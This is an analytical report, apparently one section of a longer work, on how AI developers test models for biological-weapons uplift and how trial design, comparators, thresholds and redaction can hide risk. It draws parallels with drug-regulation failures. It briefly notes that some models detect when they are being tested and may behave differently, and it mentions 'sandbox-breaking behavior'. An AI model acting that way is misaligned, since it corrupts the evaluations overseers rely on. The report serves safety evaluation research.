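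| BIA 10-2474 | Animal studies, limited tests of selectivity, and a protocol with loose rules for raising the dose | Evidence missing, because nobody had run a broad enzyme screen; reviewers did not question the dose increases | The hospital in Rennes, then ANSM's expert committee; the mechanism remains uncertain | A little. Outsiders could have criticised the protocol, but the warning signs in people emerged during the trial |

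## How AI models are tested for biological risk and who sees the results

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, a company can release an AI model without any agency's approval. The developer tests the model or pays others to do it, decides whether the results are acceptable, and publishes some of them in a system card, a report released with the model.

In a biological risk assessment, the developer has to judge whether the model would help someone cause mass harm. A drug harms the person who takes it, but a model would do harm through what a user did with its advice, so the developer must estimate how much the model adds to what that user could already do. Researchers call this uplift. Suppose 10% of people can produce a sound plan for a difficult laboratory task with internet search alone, and 30% can if they also have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If the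 comparison group could also use last year's model, and 25% of them succeeded, the uplift would be only 5 points. The choice of comparator matters as much here as it did for rofecoxib.

Nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks, so every test uses a surrogate endpoint, as the rosiglitazone trials did with blood sugar. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, points out in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that a model can carry out a cyberattack entirely inside computers, but a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous ability in biology to emerge gradually, without a single clear threshold.

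### Kinds of test

The cheapest tests are question sets that a computer can mark. Some check what a model knows, and others ask it to explain why an experiment failed, interpret an image or write code for laboratory machines. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included virology tasks with and without images, questions about bioweapons, and short problems in computational biology. SecureBio combines several such tests into one score, its Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly over successive model generations. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) cites SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that models now outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

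Some newer models score lower on SecureBio's index than older ones from the same developer because the developer has added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. A low score can therefore reflect either a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer. To tell which, testers need a version of the model without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

A low score from such a version is reassuring if the testers have tried hard to get good answers. A high score is harder to interpret, because the index alone cannot show that a higher-scoring model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article asked how anyone could prove that it does.

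In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, as a malicious user might, and judge how useful its answers would be. They can follow up on suspicious answers and notice problems that no fixed set of questions covers. But their assessment is an opinion, and a specialist may not notice where a beginner would get stuck.

Developers also set planning exercises, in which people use the model on a long task and experts grade the result. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card, quotes the main findings:

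- No report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 days for the previous model, Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model made frequent errors of judgment, such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was.

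If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 120 hours, which implies that the model made people about seven times faster. This figure comes from graders' estimates, not from timing people who worked without the model.

An uplift trial directly compares people who have an AI model's help with people who don't. *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one, by Anthropic. The list is part of a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. OpenAI had published a larger trial of GPT-4 in early 2024, so the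 list appears to count only recent models.

These trials usually end with a written plan. A 2025 study by the research group Active Site instead measured how well novices did in a real laboratory. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models found that the models' advice was often wrong.

Developers combine these methods. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests for two levels of danger. Assessments at the higher level now depend mostly on the slow, expensive methods, because the strongest models get nearly full marks on many automated tests. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points to this dependence on work by human experts. The newest automated test for the higher level that it could find dated from May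 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, which leaves little time for a large trial of each.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it writes and can revise. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of reading notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones.

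Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in the spring of 2026. The older version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies. To reach the threshold, a model now has to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new version is harder to reach, since a model could greatly speed up a competent team without being able to replace a leading specialist.

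The difference soon mattered when, in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet placed it below CB-2. That description is close to the older wording, though it does not specify novel weapons.

Since then Anthropic has made the same judgment about several more models, including Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026) and Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 22 September 2026).

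| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Below, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Below, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Below; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Below, despite better results in the expert exercise |

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, so it applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on its strongest public models. It placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold, and those weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic also applies CB-1 to the mid-range Sonnet 5.5, so the level is no longer reserved for the most powerful models.

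Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have put it above. By contrast, the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs published its limits of 1.8 and 1.3 in advance, so a sponsor could not decide after the trial how much risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz also doubts that judging each model as a small improvement on the last will reveal when one becomes dangerous.

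*Section 2*, from the same reading notes as *CB Threat Models*, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. One argument for this change is that tests go out of date quickly, and a fixed score on an obsolete test would be useless. But a company could still publish, before each round of testing, the feasibility score or time saving that would change its conclusion about the risk.

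### OpenAI's "High" level

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. The higher level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

To decide whether a model reaches the High level, OpenAI's framework compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline captures the total increase in help, which could become large even if each model improved only slightly on the last. But it is now hard to recruit people who work as they did in 2021, so the comparison is partly a matter of judgment.

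OpenAI first applied the High level to biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm but would add the safeguards as a precaution. It has kept that approach since.

This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, much as European regulators did when they suspended rosiglitazone. Anthropic takes a similar approach at CB-1, but not at CB-2, where it has released models after judging that they probably fall short of the threshold. One reason may be that both companies already have safeguards for the lower level, whereas treating a model as CB-2 would require stronger protections and could delay its release.

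### What a threshold changes for users

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells its strongest model in two forms. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access through a verification programme.

Fable uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and block the risky ones. They block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing of Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, and the drop could mean that the classifiers now block fewer harmless requests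 by mistake. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of blocks alone, because it counts harmless and dangerous requests together.

This arrangement resembles the FDA's special programme for rosiglitazone. It also means that the risk depends on both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. A developer could assess the first correctly and still be wrong about the second.

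### Who can see the test results

The table sets out what each party normally sees.

| Who | What they see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All results, the model without safeguards, and unreleased models | Yes |
| Contracted testers | What the developer agrees to show them | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some models before release, by voluntary agreement | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Some models before release, by voluntary agreement | No |
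| EU AI Office | Safety reports from companies that signed the EU's code of practice, and documents it demands | Not beforehand, though the Commission can restrict a model later |
| Public | System cards, redacted risk reports and the model with its safeguards | No |

Outside testers therefore depend on the developer much as reviewers of TGN1412 depended on TeGenero's brochure. In one respect they depend on it more, because a drug regulator can refuse permission if the sponsor withholds information. According to SecureBio, access varies between developers, companies often decide what the testers may examine, and nobody has to act on the findings. SecureBio would benefit if governments required outside testing, but its complaint is consistent with the fact that these arrangements are voluntary.

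A list of testers can also make a model seem more thoroughly checked than it was. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation firm Frontier Design and the research group METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. But METR specialises in how well models work on their own, and the findings Mowshowitz quotes from its report concern automated AI research, not biology. METR also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, so a tester's results may not apply exactly to the model the public gets.

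The American government has no approval process for AI models, but it has intervened after a release. According to SecureBio, when Anthropic opened Fable to the public in June 2026, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to bring them back. The government acted very fast against a model already in use, unlike the FDA with rofecoxib. SecureBio criticizes officials for relying on informal conversations instead of an established procedure, and worries that they will improvise in the same way over biology, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

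The EU AI Office comes closest to a drug regulator's position. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send it a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The EU's AI Act also allows the office to demand documents and run its own tests on a model. But the report is the developer's own account of its tests. The office would have to ask for the underlying results, and like the FDA's reviewers in 1999, it can ask only for results it suspects exist.

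Outside researchers mostly work from published documents. MCNAIR did so for the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, and *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. Neither could repeat the tests. Fable's classifiers protect the public, but they also block the questions a biology tester most needs to ask, which prevents independent checks unless the developer grants special access.

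### What developers redact, and why

A system card describes the tests of a single model when it is released. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover its models together and examine in more depth whether the overall risk is acceptable. Early in 2026, Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on how much the company may redact. In some circumstances, the policy also provides for outside reviewers to see a version with few or no redactions.

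Companies give two main reasons for withholding material. The first is commercial, since test results can reveal how a company trains its models, and drug companies have long defended trade secrets in the same way. The second is that the exact questions in a biology test, and a model's best answers, might help someone build a weapon. This has no close equivalent in drug regulation, because a table of heart attacks in a drug trial does not help anyone cause them. Published questions can also end up in the data used to train the next model, which would then score well because it had already seen them.

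California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, lets developers redact the required safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The EU's code similarly lets companies shorten what they publish to protect their safeguards and sensitive commercial information.

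Safety is a strong reason to keep test questions and answers secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the facts that a statistician would want first. A developer could publish the size of each group, what the comparison group was allowed to use, how the graders scored the work, and every average with its confidence interval, without telling anyone how to make a weapon. Anthropic disclosed much of this about its 2025 uplift trial, including the group sizes and the name of the grader.

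### New commitments and laws in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or control how fast the most advanced models improve. The news agency ANI reported that he committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see work in progress. This matters because Bial and Biotrial learned the most important facts about BIA 10-2474 during the trial, after ANSM had finished its review. How much embedded evaluators help will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish findings the company dislikes. Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after the call, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested it before release.

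On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor who checked only that a company followed its own procedures would have missed the main problem with TGN1412, because that trial seems to have met the standards of its time.

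State laws go further by binding companies, but so far they have focused on disclosure. California requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SecureBio reports that Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of independent verification organisations. Under such a scheme, developers would volunteer their systems for expert checks against safety benchmarks and receive a seal of approval if they passed.

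SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. It also wants the government to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit models for testing and fix the problems found. That would give companies a reason to look for problems. Drug sponsors often had no such reason. But the protection would also need to depend on disclosing the test results.

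### Drug review as a precedent

In May 2026, officials in Washington discussed checking AI models before release as the FDA checks drugs, but the accord that followed in September gave no agency that power. The AI Now Institute favours borrowing from drug review, mainly because it forces companies to produce evidence they would not otherwise collect, and because the FDA runs its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's. Carpenter and Ezell add that the power to refuse approval gives firms a reason to test more thoroughly, but they doubt that the system would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas it is hard to define which version of an AI model a regulator would be approving. Drug reviewers can usually estimate the probability of a harm, but nobody can do that reliably for a biological attack that has never happened. Hospitals and professional bodies also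 make it hard to hide a drug trial, while a company can test a model entirely on its own computers. AI Now accepts some of these points and notes that AI developers seldom make claims specific enough to test, and that the people an AI system harms are often not its users. These objections apply most strongly to a single yes-or-no approval, and less to a rule requiring developers to run specified tests and give a regulator the full results. Such a rule would be useful even if nobody could agree on exactly where a model becomes too dangerous to release.

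## How test design could hide biological risk in an AI assessment

The mistakes that hid harm in the drug cases often came from ordinary choices about test design, such as how many people to enrol, what to compare them with and which animal to use. AI developers make similar choices when they test a model for biological risk. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have published enough trials to show which of these mistakes happen in practice.

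### A null result read as safety

In 2007 GSK's head of research called the interim results of the RECORD trial "very reassuring", although the trial had too few heart attacks to show whether rosiglitazone caused them. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it ran a small uplift trial, found no significant difference and concluded that its model gave no dangerous help.

The largest public trial of this kind is the Active Site laboratory study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks relevant to building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.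 The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone got a list of goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had chosen the main endpoint in advance. A participant had to complete three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table combines these results with the task-by-task figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

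| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The ratio of the two success rates on the core tasks is 0.79. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or 0.65, so the simplest 95% interval is 0.79 × e^(±1.96 × 0.65), or about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and obtained 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple a novice's chance of finishing, but its results are consistent with the models cutting that chance to a quarter or raising it two and a half times.

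The result surprised forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The trial does not exclude that ratio of 2.25, but it does exclude the gap of 15 percentage points, because the data allow anything from roughly 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. The forecasts were wrong partly because so few novices succeeded in either group.

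Low success rates also sharply reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. At the success rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The formula that gave 4,700 patients per group for a doubled heart attack rate gives about 320 novices per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

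The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI assistance helped at all. They ran this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it carries less weight than the registered endpoint.

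Other results also suggest a small benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference.

If a model raised a novice's chance at each of three independent steps by a quarter, the chance of completing all three would nearly double (1.25³ = 1.95). The trial did not follow this pattern. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had finished the core sequence. If those two successes were independent, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have finished. The real figures were higher in both groups, which suggests that the same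 few able people succeeded at both steps, with or without a model.

Active Site wrote that it had "some confidence there was not a large effect" and that a larger sample was needed. It did not claim that the null result showed safety. After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction was reasonable because the trial showed that novices find this work harder than experts had thought, whether or not models help them.

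Much smaller trials can provide almost no evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, partly because everyone did well on the basic tasks. If four of the eight had had access to Claude and all four had succeeded, while three of the other four had failed, a standard test would still have given a one-sided *p*-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Anthropic acknowledged that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

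To avoid this error, a developer can state before a trial the largest uplift it would accept, then report whether the upper end of the confidence interval falls below that limit, as sponsors of new diabetes drugs had to do after 2008. Suppose the limit were a doubling of the success rate. By the formula for those diabetes trials, the trial would need about 87 successes to give a model with no effect a 90% chance of passing. At a 6% success rate, that would take roughly 1,400 novices. Hong and colleagues had nine successes, so a developer that reported "no significant uplift" from a trial of this size would not have shown that its model met the limit.

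### A comparator that makes a model look harmless

Merck could attribute the higher rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib in VIGOR to a protective effect of naproxen, the comparison drug, because the trial had no placebo group. A comparison drug can also conceal a harm if it causes the same harm, as ibuprofen and diclofenac probably did in rofecoxib's approval trials. An AI trial conceals risk in the same way if its comparison group also has AI help.

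Internet search used to give these trials a comparison group without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use AI tools at home after a session. If half the comparison group secretly used the model under test, the trial would measure only about half of the real uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI search summaries and banned work outside the sessions. Four of the 76 people in their internet group admitted occasionally using AI to study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

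The internet-only group was also hard to outperform for ordinary reasons. More than half of its members grew human cells without AI. People can learn much of this work by watching someone do it, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

In its 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic compared groups using Claude with a group using the internet. Plans scored 25% on average in the internet group, 42% in the group using Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% in the group using the stronger Claude Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic reported the uplift over the internet group as ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

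The upper limit makes little sense as published. With a comparison group averaging 25%, a model would have to score five times that, or 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would require a score of 105% if it means a gap of 80 points. Neither score is possible if the top mark is 100%. Anthropic may have assumed a comparison group averaging 20%, because a perfect plan would then meet both limits exactly.

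The trial's margin of error extended above the lower limit of 2.8. Anthropic gave the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but did not explain the "±" in its description of the results. On the most favourable reading, 13 is the standard deviation, the typical spread between participants. With ten people in each group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio would then run from about 1.8 to 3.6. If 13 is instead half the width of a confidence interval, the range is wider. Anthropic also considered 2.53 too close to its limit and gave the model stronger safeguards.

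A developer that compared each new model only with the last one would have reached a different result. Anthropic's previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 compared with the internet, so Opus 4's gain over it would have been about 1.65 (2.53 ÷ 1.53), well within the limit. If six successive models each improved on the last by 20%, the sixth would help about three times as much as the starting point (1.2⁶ = 2.99). Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 warns of a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology tests. The company guarded against this by measuring success against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

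In 2026 Anthropic has relied more on comparisons with models already on sale. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already public. It made a similar argument about Opus 5.5. This is a sensible way to decide whether one more release adds risk, since withholding a model achieves little if the public can already use an equally capable one. But any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one, and no one has to assess the total risk from all the releases.

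A trial would separate these questions if one group had the internet but no AI help, another had the best model already on sale, and a third had the new model. If the group with the new model did only slightly better than the group with the old one, but both did far better than the group without AI, the developer would know that the earlier release had already raised the risk.

### Stand-ins that do not carry over

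The macaques that tolerated the drug TGN1412 lacked the cells through which it injured people. AI tests also use substitutes that are easier to study than the real danger. They use quizzes instead of tests of practical skill, students instead of attackers, and harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones.

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests by June 2025. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found nothing published on biological testing by four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Models had outscored human experts on most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes real work difficult. One set, for example,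 asks a model to find errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Other tests gave conflicting results even for the same model. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its weaker predecessor and far below the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. On one of two long computer-based tasks, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considered a reason for stronger safeguards. The company blamed unreliable human marking for some of the variation in scores on the question set.

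Two trials published in February 2026 show how far quiz scores can differ from laboratory results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. In the Active Site trial, which tested laboratory work with models of the same generation, the best estimate of the benefit was about 1.4 times. The difference was probably due to the tasks. In the laboratory, participants had to judge by eye whether cells were healthy and keep samples clean, and the models' frequent errors in designing DNA wasted their time and materials.

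Quizzes therefore seem to have overstated the danger of novices using models in a laboratory in 2025, but testing novices may have understated the risk from models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the tools. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show an adviser. Uplift could increase without any new model if people learn to use models better or developers build software that requires less skill.

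Novices also don't represent trained biologists or state programmes. Someone who already understands the subject can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so the same model might help them more. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors writes that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit the experts, decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and supervise it more closely. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns that kind of work, so the best public trial is of little use for judging whether a model has reached it.

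The remaining substitution is in the tasks, which stand in for a real attack. Participants in the Active Site trial made a harmless virus that is generally easier to build than a dangerous one, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Ho and Berg note that such simplifications can bias the result in either direction. A trial may overstate uplift by removing obstacles that an attacker would face, or understate it because eight weeks is short and volunteers are less determined than attackers. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to consider a stronger result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thus treated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory as roughly a doubling of the real danger, but nobody can check that judgment directly.

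The choice between reporting a model's average score and its best score depends on who the developer imagines using the model. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on Anthropic's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That is reasonable for a novice but less so for an expert, who could discard some of the bad answers. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, which would make any score less reliable.

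To find out whether a quiz can stand in for a laboratory test, researchers could run several generations of models through both. The quiz would be a useful early warning if laboratory success rose with quiz scores, but if laboratory success stayed near 6% as scores climbed, the quiz would be measuring something else. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a related case for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and against requiring tests that lack them. SecureBio, which writes many of the quizzes, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that laboratory uplift studies are the strongest evidence, but argues that question sets are still useful as weaker evidence.

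### Results that arrive after the decision

In Rennes, Bial and Biotrial began giving volunteers 50 mg of BIA 10-2474 before the laboratory had measured how much of the drug was in the blood of those who had taken 20 mg. AI developers face the same temptation to proceed without earlier results whenever a trial takes longer than the time between model releases.

According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers gave participants two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so nobody had either for the whole trial. A team of four spent more than a year on the project. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and by then developers had already replaced the models it tested.

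A result about an old model is useful if the new one has the same weaknesses. The participants struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools designed for biology make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. After seeing the result, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low. The same people had overestimated the 2025 models, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI scores on written tests would rise.

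Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, before it had finished testing Sonnet 4 for uplift. Its uplift trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and the company planned further work after release. It did not expect the new results to change its decision. It was probably right, because Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4 on most of the other tests, but those results would come too late to inform the release.

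The METR essay proposes a trial of several models about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but the essay describes the main obstacle as finding people who can organise such studies. If a new trial began every six months and took eight months to report, as the Active Site trial did, the latest results would always describe models that were between 8 and 14 months old. A continuous trial, which the essay also suggests, could shorten the delay by recruiting new participants as each model came out.

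His plan depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. The developer can do that if people use the model through its own servers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and a worrying result six months later would come too late. The trial for such a model would have to happen before release, as it does for a drug.

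Outsiders could spot this problem if system cards listed the model version and date of each test, along with the date of the release decision. A developer would then have to explain why a result from an older model still applied, or admit that it had no current result.

### Small studies that nobody pools

Most of rosiglitazone's trials were too small to reveal a heart risk, and outsiders could pool them only because a legal settlement had made GSK publish summaries on its website. AI uplift trials are smaller and fewer, and they have no equivalent website. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute could list only Anthropic's, so there was little to combine. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory trials as pilots with ten people or fewer.

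Small trials can mislead even if every developer reports its results honestly. If five developers each ran a trial as large as Active Site's, with the same low success rate, on models that double a novice's odds of finishing, each trial would have a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. There is about a 75% chance that at least three of the five trials would find no significant effect, and a reader who counted results would then conclude that the models were probably harmless. If the developers pooled their data, they would have about an 85% chance of detecting the effect.

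Today's trials can't be combined this way because they measure different things. Anthropic scored written plans, Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, and Hong and colleagues counted people who completed laboratory work, so an average of 2.53, 4.16 and 0.79 would be meaningless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because researchers use the word for different questions. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues identify a deeper problem, that the few published studies make different assumptions about which threats matter. They add that none of the small studies had tested models trained specifically on biological data, either alone or combined with chatbots and laboratory robots.

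Developers also rarely run each other's tests. Ho and Berg give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable overall as Opus 4 but never went through Anthropic's planning trial, so readers could not tell whether it would have scored above or below Anthropic's limit. Most directly comparable results come from the public question sets, many of which are now too easy to separate the strongest models.

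Several large developers already share SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio helped pay for the Active Site trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored. The two funders each had one representative on the board that advised on the trial's design and authorised its publication, but neither could decide how the researchers ran it. Developers could share the cost of a larger trial, since each additional trial can reuse the same staff and tasks.

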